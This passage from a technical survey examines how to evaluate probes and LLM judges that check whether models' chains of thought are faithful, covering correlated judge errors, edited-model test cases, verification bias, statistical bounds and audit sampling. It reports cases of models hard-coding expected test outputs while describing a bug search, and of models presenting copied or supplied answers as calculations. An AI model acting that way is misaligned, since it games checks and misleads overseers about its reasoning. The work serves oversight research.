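Random error is a much smaller problem for a latent class model. If a probe's verdict changes from run to run for reasons unrelated to the chain, its mistakes are independent of other probes' mistakes, as the model assumes. Such mistakes lower J and make the estimates less precise, but don't bias them. Arcuschin and colleagues measured this kind of error when they repeated their test of reversed questions on eight models with low rates of unfaithfulness, using 100 responses per question instead of 20. On average, 76.5% of the flagged pairs stayed flagged. They take this as a sign that their results are stable, though nearly a quarter of the flags disappeared.

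It would therefore be good news if, as Mohammad and colleagues report, random variation caused over 80% of the instability in detectors' verdicts. Their own results support that figure for only one of the six detectors. They trained four copies of each detector with different random starting points and measured how often the copies disagreed about the same chain. They then compared this with how often a verdict changed when they altered the chain in ways that shouldn't affect its faithfulness, such as paraphrasing it:

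| Detector | Verdicts that changed | Due to random variation | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention stability | 28.2% | 23.2% | 82% |
| Mentions of planted cues | 31.0% | 9.3% | 30% |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 28.0% | 8.4% | 30% |
| Hidden states | 25.0% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Mixed features | 27.0% | 8.1% | 30% |
| SIFT, the researchers' own | 10.2% | 2.8% | 27% |

For the other five, about 70% of the instability came from the alterations. Four of the shares are exactly 30%, which would be a strange coincidence for four separate measurements. A detector that changes its verdict when the chain is paraphrased is making a systematic error, which another detector could easily share. The study also reports only moderate agreement between detectors, with a kappa of 0.38, but this figure comes from just two detectors.

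### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language-model judges are the cheapest way to get many verdicts on the same explanation, so their independence matters most in practice. The standard measure converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If r is 0, the panel is equivalent to k independent votes, and if r is 1, it is equivalent to one.

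*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied this to nine models from seven families. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the truth. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

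The study found that some items being hard for everyone explained only about 7% of the shortfall, based on grouping items by how much the 100 people had disagreed. Adding more judges wouldn't help much, because at a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited panel is equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. Their main panel used five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, and these ten judges were worth about 3.5 votes. The researchers then compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses:

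| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| Frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

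Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent shared errors. The panel of three frontier judges from different providers was the most accurate but also the most dependent. Its judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

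Wrong labels in the benchmarks may explain part of this. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake, which matters most for judges with few real errors. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but those judges make many more real errors.

None of these tasks involved faithfulness, where judges may share more errors because a well-written rationalisation is designed to persuade, and judges with similar training are likely to find similar text persuasive. An average correlation can also hide shared errors. Hossain and colleagues show that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the measured correlation may fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

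#### Asking the same judge again

Repeated queries to one judge are even less independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* asked seven open-weight models to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer, ten times for each item. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten queries provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

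The study then fitted the usual latent class model, which treats the number of positive verdicts on an item as a mixture of two binomial distributions. It compared the results with human labels in 42 combinations of the seven models with different prompts and datasets. The latent class model's 95% intervals for the rate of false acceptance never contained the value from the labels, and it underestimated the judge's total error rate every time. An extreme case shows why. If a judge accepts a wrong answer ten times out of ten, the item looks just like a right answer, so the model counts all ten errors as correct verdicts.

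The study's solution is a beta-binomial model. Each item gets its own probability of acceptance, which comes from a beta distribution whose average depends on whether the answer is really right. One extra parameter, ρ, is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, and it multiplies the variance of the average verdict by

1 + (N − 1)·ρ

where N is the number of queries. Estimating ρ raises the minimum from three queries per item to five. With four, there are as many free counts as unknowns, but two different sets of values can produce identical data.

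On the balanced set, the new model's 95% intervals for prevalence and false acceptance contained the true value about 90% of the time. This is a large improvement, and evaluators who query a judge repeatedly should at least make this correction. But the model relies on the assumed shape of the beta distributions, because repeated verdicts contain no other sign of which consistent answers are mistakes. As ρ approaches 1, the information from that shape vanishes, and no number of queries can distinguish the judge's errors from its correct verdicts.

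### Models that allow for shared errors

Statisticians usually model shared errors, and researchers have begun to do this for language-model judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from physics in which the probability of a set of votes depends on each judge's own tendency and on a term for every pair of judges. Medical statisticians call this the log-linear model.

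They prove that ignoring dependence can reverse a verdict even when the evaluator knows every judge's error rates exactly. For example, suppose that prevalence is 30% and the evaluator combines probe C with two judges. Each judge is as accurate as probe B, but the second is a copy of the first. Both judges flag an explanation and C passes it. An evaluator who assumes that the judges are independent will calculate a 70% chance that the explanation is unfaithful. Counting the copied verdict only once gives the correct figure, 40%.

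They also prove that a larger panel does not always fix this. In one of their constructions, every judge is better than chance, but sometimes nearly all of them are wrong together. A method that assumes independence treats the near-unanimous vote as overwhelming evidence, so adding judges does not eliminate its errors. If the method instead uses the correct dependence structure, it can detect this pattern, and its error rate goes to zero as the panel grows.

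When the dependence between judges is the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with a threshold that accounts for the dependence. When the dependence differs between classes, the rule must also use which pairs of judges agree. With six judges, the dependence-aware method did better than the usual ones on real data about relevance, toxicity and summaries. But a model with separate pair terms for each class has too many unknowns for a panel of three or four judges.

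*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different cause of dependence, which is that judges may share biases such as a preference for long answers or a certain style. The method infers several hidden factors at once, one of which is true quality and the others shared biases. It first estimates which judges are directly linked to each other and which agree only through a hidden factor. For yes-or-no verdicts, it then sorts the judges into three groups that are independent given the hidden factors and uses the average three-way products of their verdicts, much as the three-test formulas do. On 12 benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods.

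With faithfulness probes, it is hard to tell which shared factor is unfaithfulness. By default, CARE treats the strongest shared factor as quality and the weaker ones as biases. That is reasonable for judges of answer quality, most of which were built to recognise it. But the strongest factor shared by faithfulness probes might well be whether the answer is wrong, and CARE would then discard unfaithfulness as a bias. Zhao and colleagues offer two alternatives to the default. One is to choose a factor that affects all the judges fairly evenly, but whether the answer is wrong could also affect all the probes evenly. The other is to use a small set of items that people have rated, which here would require some explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

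Both methods solve the problem of judges that agree too much. Neither can tell what the agreement is about without help from outside.

### Mixing probes that observe different things

If judges share errors because they read the same text in similar ways, an evaluator could combine a judge with an intervention and an activation classifier. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that variety helps. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges correlated at only 0.07, so adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the number of effective votes. Even so, the majority vote of the three frontier judges from different providers was slightly better without the weak judges.

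The only direct evidence for faithfulness is one comparison in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. On 144 chains with wrong answers from a Llama model, the judge's scores and an activation classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.05. The two scores together detected unfaithful chains slightly but significantly better than the judge's scores alone.

Both probes were weak detectors on these chains, with AUROCs of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. If they had the same target, independent errors and scores that followed bell curves, their correlation would be between 0.05 and 0.08. The observed correlation of 0.05 is therefore about what a latent class model would predict, and it doesn't show that the two detect different things. With only 144 chains, it is also compatible with no correlation.

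Probes that have less in common are less likely to share errors but more likely to measure different properties. When two probes agree as weakly as these do, the data can hardly show whether they make separate errors about the same property or measure different ones. The activation classifier in this comparison was also trained on the expert labels, although a latent class analysis is supposed to work without them.

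More data would help, but an evaluator would need about 1,600 chains to have a good chance of telling a correlation of 0.07 from zero, and many more to estimate error rates from it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* reports that the unlearning probe takes about 25 minutes per chain for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, running it on 1,600 chains one after another would take about four weeks.

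## Building cases where faithfulness is known

Many of the difficulties so far would shrink if evaluators had some explanations whose faithfulness they already knew. They could measure a probe's sensitivity and specificity directly, see whether two probes share errors, and check whether a hidden class is unfaithfulness or something else. Doctors can't create patients with a known disease status. A laboratory can add bacteria to a blood sample and confirm that a test detects them, but that reveals little about how the test will perform on patients. Language model researchers have more freedom because they can change what a model knows, what its prompt contains and what it has learned to do. If they set the cause of an answer in this way, they have a known case, which is an explanation whose faithfulness they know from how they built the case, without using a probe.

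### Editing what the model knows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited a model in two ways so that both versions would give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they edited one version to say that Rihanna is a researcher and the other to say that she is a lawyer. Both should answer No when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation that she is a researcher and not a singer is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

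The researchers built such pairs for four tasks. In the counting task, a model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two if an edit makes the model treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. The analogy task has the form "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to ...". A model can solve it by using the fact that both cities are capitals or merely that each is a city in its country, and the edits remove the first option from one version. The fourth task uses 200 yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, one of which the researchers changed. In the main experiments, the researchers prepared the explanations to match the edits, and the edited models did not write them.

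The score for a probe is its diagnosticity, D:

D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher faithfulness score) / (all pairs)

The probe scores both explanations on the same edited model, and the study uses 0.50 as the baseline for guessing. The first figure in each cell of the table is for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and the second for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Probe | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Several facts |
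|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing the chain with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Added mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
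| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Every probe had at least one measurement that was not significantly above 0.50. Paraphrasing, which rewords the chain and treats a changed answer as a sign of unfaithfulness, came closest. It scored above 0.50 in all eight measurements, but significantly so in only five.

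The dots test favoured the faithful explanation in 82% of fact-checking pairs with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma. Reversing the test's verdicts on Gemma would have been more accurate. This violates the assumption of constant accuracy more directly than anything in Young's counts, because the labels here don't depend on a second probe.

#### Why pass-or-fail probes score near zero

Under the formula for D, the faithful explanation must score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a miss. Simulatability and counterfactual edits almost always produce ties. For simulatability, this is because both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so an outsider will predict that answer from either one. The counterfactual test inserts a random word into the question, and it usually ties because neither prepared explanation is likely to mention that word.

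CC-SHAP avoids ties because its score is already continuous. For the four tests that alter the chain, the researchers replaced the usual pass-or-fail verdicts with scores based on how much the model's answer probability changes. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the dots test on Qwen's fact-checking pairs drops from 0.82 to 0.008, and truncation from 0.75 to 0.03.

For pass-or-fail probes, 0.50 is the wrong baseline. A probe that flagged explanations by tossing a coin would rank the faithful one higher in only a quarter of pairs. Its Youden index would still be 0, because

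J = D − (share of pairs in which the unfaithful explanation gets the higher score)

But the last term can't be negative, so J is never larger than D. A diagnosticity of 0.008 therefore means the dots test, used in the usual way, was practically uninformative on these pairs.

Zaman and Srivastava recommend continuous scores, which preserve information that a pass-or-fail rule discards. But someone who wants to flag explanations still has to choose a cut-off. Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same answer, while an evaluator normally has only one explanation per question. If scores vary much more between questions than within pairs, a probe can have a high D even though no cut-off separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

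#### Whether the edits took hold

The labels are right only if each edited model used its new fact. The researchers checked this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The explanation that matches a model's edit should have lower perplexity under that model than the other explanation. This was true for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits contradicted very well-known facts. The labels for the analogy task are therefore doubtful, and the two highest scores in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.90 and 0.94, are from that task.

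Even a good result on this check is weak evidence. In the main experiments, the edit was a sentence in the prompt that stated the new fact and asked the model to use it. An explanation that repeats the prompt will be unsurprising whether or not the fact influenced the answer.

The researchers also tried a method that changes Qwen's weights. It did not reproduce Qwen's two best results: on fact-checking, the dots test's score fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and truncation's fell from 0.75 to 0.48. The researchers report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task and conclude that the choice of method matters little. That correlation comes mainly from simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score close to zero with both methods. Across the other six rows of the table, the correlation is about −0.4.

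### Problems with a computable answer to every edit

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, generated arithmetic problems in which each line depends on earlier ones. Suppose S1 is 4 + 5, S2 is S1 × 2 and S3 is S2 − 3, so the answer is 15. An edit replaces the second line with "S2 = 12 (given)", and a program calculates the new answer, 9. A model that works through the steps should give 9, while one that copied 15 from elsewhere in the prompt would give 15 again.

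The program has the right answer to every edited problem, so it can also score a model that got the original problem wrong. This is hard to do with ordinary questions because an edited reasoning step seldom has a single correct consequence.

The label is a reliable check of the arithmetic but a much less reliable measure of faithfulness. The model solves the edited problem in a separate run, so the result doesn't establish whether the chain it wrote for the original problem is faithful. An arithmetic slip or a missing answer also counts as a failure to follow the edit. The edited wording may cause some failures too. Qwen3.8-Max solved all 20 of its original problems but only 12 of the edited ones.

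#### What happens when only correct answers count

The main result concerns a common shortcut in evaluation, which is to score only the cases where the model answered correctly. These are the counts for the Chinese model GLM-5.3:

| | Followed the edit | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

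If failure to follow the edit counts as unfaithful, 49.3% of all cases are unfaithful, but only 41.9% of those with a right answer. An evaluator who dropped the wrong answers would report a figure 7.4 percentage points too low. With A = 1 when the model follows the edit and C = 1 when its original answer is right, the gap is

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1) = 0.0379 / 0.515 = 0.074

This is an identity, so it needs no assumptions. The gap is zero if following the edit is uncorrelated with answering correctly, or if the model is always right.

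Three other models that made mistakes had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points in the same direction. The two smallest gaps could be due to chance, but the pooled result is clear. One reason for the gaps is that models are less likely both to be right and to follow the edit on hard problems. On problems with one editable operation, GLM-5.3 was right 75% of the time and followed the edit 92% of the time. With seven operations, these figures were 42% and 32%. Differences in the number of operations account for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained.

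#### The comparison with verification bias

Medicine has a similar problem when only some patients receive the reference standard. Doctors are more willing to order an invasive biopsy after a positive test than after a negative one. If researchers calculate accuracy from the biopsied patients alone, their estimate is distorted by verification bias.

Probe A from the running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an evaluator establishes the truth for all 310 explanations that the probe flags but for only a tenth of the 690 that it passes. The verified cases include 240 correct flags and 6 misses, so sensitivity appears to be 98% instead of 80%. They also include 63 correct passes and 70 false alarms, so specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%.

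Dropping wrong answers is a related mistake, but it selects cases by the model's answer rather than the probe's verdict. It therefore distorts prevalence directly, and it also distorts a probe's estimated accuracy if the probe works better on right answers than on wrong ones, as the judge in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* did.

Statisticians can correct verification bias by weighting the verified patients to represent the unverified ones, if they know what determined who was verified. In the example, each verified pass would count ten times. Pan and Pan tried a similar correction, weighting right answers by the number of operations, but it removed only 23% to 34% of the gap. The number of operations evidently captures only part of what makes a problem hard for the model. Evaluators who can score every case avoid verification bias.

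They also examined how 18 papers had selected their cases. Arcuschin and colleagues used only correct answers in their analysis of shortcuts on competition maths problems, though not in their test of reversed questions. Tutek and colleagues kept only questions to which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Hint tests include only cases where the answer switched. The resulting rates describe different groups of explanations, which is another reason not to compare the rates directly.

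The filter can also remove the clearest cases of unfaithfulness. In a small follow-up experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received instructions to rely on a "definitive" value that was wrong. It gave that value as its answer in all 12 problems. In one, it derived the correct result in its reasoning before substituting the supplied value. An evaluator who scored only correct answers would have discarded all 12 cases.

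### Labels from people who read the chains

*Two Regimes* used expert labels from *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a different kind of resource in which people label explanations that models wrote under ordinary conditions. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* contains more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models on 378 questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful.

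They worked in three rounds. Each expert first labelled every chain alone and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed the chains on which they disagreed or lacked confidence. In the last round, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they still couldn't settle. During the discussions, they worked out eight signs of unfaithfulness:

| The chain rationalises a settled answer | The reasoning breaks down |
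|---|---|
| It argues for the chosen answer and neglects the others | It skips essential steps |
| It barely analyses the rejected options | It reverses a conclusion without explanation |
| It changes earlier conclusions to fit the answer | Its reasons are weak or irrelevant |
| It expresses confidence without support | Most of its steps are invalid |

Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness. The instructions rightly told the experts that a chain with factual or logical errors can still be faithful. But all eight signs are properties of the text, so if a model recalls a fact and goes straight to the answer, a chain that accurately describes this may still get the label "unfaithful" for skipping steps.

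In one published example, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. The chain of reasoning traces the word to the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it never stood for anything. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. It is hard to find a reversal in the steps they cite, and even a real one would be a flaw in the argument that didn't show what produced the answer.

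Cohen's kappa between the two experts was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. These figures measure agreement after the experts had discussed the difficult cases and discarded the unresolved ones, not how often two people would independently reach the same verdict, let alone how often that verdict is right. The experts may do better than Levy and colleagues' participants, who barely beat guessing, but they too saw only the text.

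This makes the benchmark much more like an expert panel than a gold standard. The panel is small, its members influenced each other, and they dropped the cases they couldn't agree on, which Kellerhuis and colleagues advise against. The panel's errors are also likely to resemble those of one type of probe, the language-model judge. Such a judge reads the same text as the experts, and the prompt that Shen and colleagues wrote for theirs repeats the experts' two main categories. On logic questions answered by a Llama model, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.46, while truncation's was −0.11. The judge may be the better probe, but a judge and a panel that respond to the same features of a text would agree even if those features had little to do with faithfulness.

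The labels also changed between versions. According to *Two Regimes*, the paper counts 389 unfaithful chains out of 1,183 (33%), while the data released in May 2026 contain 340 out of 1,303 (26%). The number of unfaithful chains with right answers fell from 185 to 107, and the share of unfaithful chains that led to a wrong answer rose from 52% to 69%. The strong link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers therefore depends partly on the version. In the released data, 56 chains also have two contradictory labels. Until July 2026, the documentation reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups.

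### Training a shortcut into the model

Researchers can also train a model to have a particular reason for its answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* does something close to this with reinforcement learning. In one task, a small Gemma model earns a reward for each arithmetic problem it answers correctly. Each prompt includes a Stanford professor's guess, which is right three times out of four, so the model can easily earn most of the reward by copying it.

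Training of this kind makes the model likely to use the shortcut but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer came from it, because the model may still do the arithmetic. Wrong guesses are more useful for labelling. If the model's answer matches a wrong guess, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so a chain that presents the answer as the result of a calculation is almost certainly unfaithful. When the guess is right, the answer is the same whether the model copied or calculated it. This method can therefore supply unfaithful cases for measuring sensitivity, but not equally certain faithful ones for measuring specificity.

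In a second task, larger Gemma models repair faulty code and earn a reward if the repaired code passes tests that the models can see. A model can cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs into the code while describing a search for the bug in its chain of thought. Anyone who reads the code can see this shortcut. Somebody still has to judge whether the model acknowledges it in the chain of thought, but that is much easier than determining what happened inside the model.

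The study's published check of its measures relied on the verdicts of four language-model judges instead of labels of this kind, so the judges' errors carry over into its results.

### Whether accuracy on built cases carries over

Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 80% on edited models or arithmetic problems. An evaluator who applies this figure to ordinary explanations must assume that the probe detects unfaithfulness equally well there. Sun warns that the ground truth in such validation studies depends on particular tasks and constructions, which limits how far the results generalise.

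*Two Regimes* tested whether two kinds of built case resemble the unfaithfulness that experts label, by training classifiers on a model's activations. If a classifier that learns to recognise built unfaithfulness also recognises the reasoning chains that experts labelled unfaithful, the built and labelled cases probably have something in common.

To produce the first kind of unfaithful explanation, the researchers gave the model an answer and instructed it to argue for it. The second kind used hints. The researchers took problems the model had got wrong and presented them again with a remark that suggested the right answer. If the model switched to that answer without mentioning the remark, they kept the new chain of thought. They compared these chains with ones from problems the model had solved unaided.

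Within each kind, the classifiers worked fairly well for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.84. The next table shows how they performed on the experts' labels, averaged over the layers of each model:

| Trained on | Tested on expert labels for | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed cases | Wrong answers | 0.43 | – |
| Instructed cases | Right answers | 0.56 | 0.52 |
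| Hint cases | Wrong answers | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Hint cases | Right answers | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Only the 0.62 result was significantly better than guessing. Instructed cases, the easiest to produce in quantity, did not match the annotated ones at all. Hint cases matched them in part. Although every hint case ends in a right answer, the classifier recognised unfaithful chains with wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the model's written reasoning did not produce its answer in either group. That would be encouraging, but they haven't identified what the groups share. It is probably more than question difficulty, because a classifier that saw only the questions did not carry over from one group to the other.

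The result also depended on the source of the hint cases. When the hints accompanied logic questions instead of maths problems, Llama's classifier no longer transferred, while Qwen's transferred slightly, with an average AUROC of 0.55.

The hint labels are less reliable than they look. When the researchers asked Llama the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of those on which the hint had supposedly changed its answer, so many of the switches might have happened anyway. Only 47 of Llama's 185 hint cases came from problems that it failed on two further attempts. The match with the experts' labels was about as strong for these 47 (0.60), but with so few cases it was no longer statistically significant.

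*Two Regimes* treats the expert labels as the natural phenomenon and concludes that instructed cases are a poor substitute for it. The mismatch could also come from the labels. A fluent rationalisation that skips no steps and considers every option shows none of the experts' eight signs, so they might well have called it faithful. If so, the instructed cases contain a kind of unfaithfulness that the annotated set misses, and detecting it would not raise a probe's score on that set. The classifiers' results can't show which explanation is right.

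Comparing the same probe's scores on both sets is more useful to an evaluator. Used in its intended direction, step removal did worse than chance on both sets, by similar amounts. Its AUROC for the two models was 0.43 and 0.29 on the experts' labels, and 0.39 and 0.25 on the hint cases. Part of this agreement comes from how the researchers built the hint set. Its faithful chains all come from problems that the model could solve, and step removal tends to misjudge such chains.

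## From probe results to figures that overseers can use

Testing a probe on known cases shows, at best, roughly how well it works. An overseer needs a figure for how faithful ordinary explanations are. Its precision depends on how much the evaluator is willing to assume, and the weakest assumptions give only a range.

### Bounds that allow any dependence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study what a set of language-model verdicts reveals about prevalence when the models' errors may be related in any way. Without outside information, the verdicts do not narrow the range of possible prevalence at all. In the running example, all three probes flag 10.2% of explanations, all three pass 46.1%, and the rest are split among the other patterns of verdicts. Suppose faithful and unfaithful explanations each produce every pattern at these rates. The observed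 rates would then be the same whether 0%, 30% or 100% of the explanations were unfaithful.

Assuming that unfaithful explanations get at least as many flags as faithful ones doesn't help, because the two could still get equal numbers. More data doesn't help either. The paper proves that if a method always reports an interval, and its 95% intervals are valid under every such possibility, the interval must run from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

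Calibration from outside changes this. Suppose the evaluator knows that a probe's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*. The probe flags at least a share *a* of the unfaithful explanations, which limits how many there can be. It also flags at most a share 1 − *b* of the faithful ones, so any flags beyond that must come from unfaithful explanations. With p for prevalence, this gives

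(flag rate + b − 1) / b ≤ p ≤ flag rate / a

Probe A flags 31%. If its sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 90%, the prevalence is between 23% and 39%. The same calculation gives 19% to 50% for probe B and 17% to 42% for probe C. All three ranges must hold, so the prevalence lies where they overlap, which is probe A's range. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a single estimate of 30% from probe A's 31% because it treats 80% and 90% as exact values instead of minimums.

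The paper applies the method to 1,000 responses that experts had labelled, 65% of them as toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%, so the bounds on the toxic share are 50% and 71%. Allowing for uncertainty in those accuracy figures widens the bounds to 47% and 74%. Adding two weaker models didn't narrow the range. But if the researchers had stored only how many models flagged each response, and not which ones, the 50% to 71% range would have been 35% to 73%. Evaluators should therefore keep every probe's result for every explanation.

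For a faithfulness test, the minimum sensitivity and specificity have to come from known cases and also hold for ordinary explanations. The evidence so far supports only low minimums, because the dots test did well on one of Zaman and Srivastava's edited models and worse than guessing on another. If an evaluator can defend a minimum of only 50% for both, a flag rate of 31% is compatible with any prevalence of unfaithful explanations from 0 to 62%.

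Bounds can be narrow when the outside information is strong. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reanalysed a rapid COVID-19 test whose reference was a PCR test. The rapid test missed 15.4% of PCR-positive patients, and an earlier interim figure was 8.3%. Obradović assumed that PCR never gives a false positive but detects only 90% of infections. The rapid test then caught at least 84.6% of that 90%, or 76% of all infections. It may also have caught some that PCR missed, but few patients were positive on the rapid test alone. Its true miss rate must therefore be between 20% and 23.9%, higher than both published figures, whatever the dependence between the tests. The bounds are this narrow because PCR's positive results were almost beyond doubt, which is not true of any faithfulness probe's results.

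### Checks that need no labels

Disagreement between probes puts a minimum on their error rates, even when nobody knows the right answers. If two yes-or-no verdicts differ, one must be wrong, so the two error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement. Young's pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed on 43.5% of the chains with sycophancy hints. If each chain has a single right answer, at least one of them is therefore wrong on at least about 22% of those chains.

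Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this logic into an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy for every judge on every type of case, and a program checks every possible answer key. If no key lets every judge meet the minimum, the alarm goes off, because at least one judge must fall short. The alarm needs no assumption about dependence and, if the program is correct, never goes off by mistake.

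The paper's example doesn't work as stated. GPT-4 and a group of researchers each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 preferred the first answer in 5 pairs and the second in 10, and judged 10 to be ties. The researchers' counts were 4, 18 and 3. The paper concludes that the two graders can't both be right more than half the time on all three types of case (first better, second better and tie). But they could be if the first answer was actually better in 4 pairs, the second was better in 16, and 5 were ties. Under the published verdicts, GPT-4 could then have been right on all 4, 10 of the 16 and all 5, and the researchers on 3 of the 4, all 16 and 3 of the 5.

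A minimum of 80% would set off the alarm. The researchers judged only 3 pairs to be ties, so at most 3 can be real ties. GPT-4 preferred the second answer only 10 times, so the second answer can be better in at most 12 pairs. The first answer must therefore be better in at least 10 pairs, but neither grader chose it more than 5 times, which is too few to meet the minimum.

The alarm can't identify which judge is wrong, and it doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel also points out that it may go off because no valid answer key exists. With faithfulness probes, this could happen because the probes measure different properties.

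### A random audit

An evaluator who can get trusted labels for some explanations can do much better. The evaluator runs a cheap probe on everything, labels a random sample, and uses the sample to correct the probe. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general form of this method that makes no assumptions about the system behind the cheap verdicts. With 1 for an unfaithful explanation or a flag and 0 otherwise, the simplest version is

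estimate = flag rate among all cases + average of (label − flag) among labelled cases

For example, suppose there are 10,000 explanations, probe B flags 35% of them, and the evaluator labels 400 at random. Among the 400, B misses 36 unfaithful explanations and wrongly flags 56 faithful ones. That is a net 20 too many, or 5% of the sample, so the estimated share of unfaithful explanations is 35% − 5% = 30%. The calculation doesn't use B's sensitivity or specificity, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume they are the same as on an earlier dataset.

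The method is a way to get more from the labels, since the 400 labels alone would also give an unbiased estimate. A noisy probe can even make the estimate less precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* has therefore led to versions with a weight λ, such as the one in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026):

estimate = λ × (flag rate among unlabelled cases) + average of (label − λ × flag) among labelled cases

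The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. In the example, the best values give these margins of error:

| Method, with 400 labels | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±4.5 |
| Probe B, λ = 1 | ±4.8 |
| Probe B, λ = 0.46 | ±4.0 |
| Probe A, λ = 0.69 | ±3.3 |

Combined with probe A, the 400 labels are worth about 740 labels alone. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the method beats labels alone only if the probe's correlation with the labels is high enough. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This minimum is about 0.05 for 400 labels and 0.2 for 27.

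The sample doesn't have to give every explanation the same chance, as long as the evaluator sets the chances in advance and records them. An inverse-probability-weighted estimator then corrects for the unequal chances:

estimate = average over all cases of [m + (R / φ) × (label − m)]

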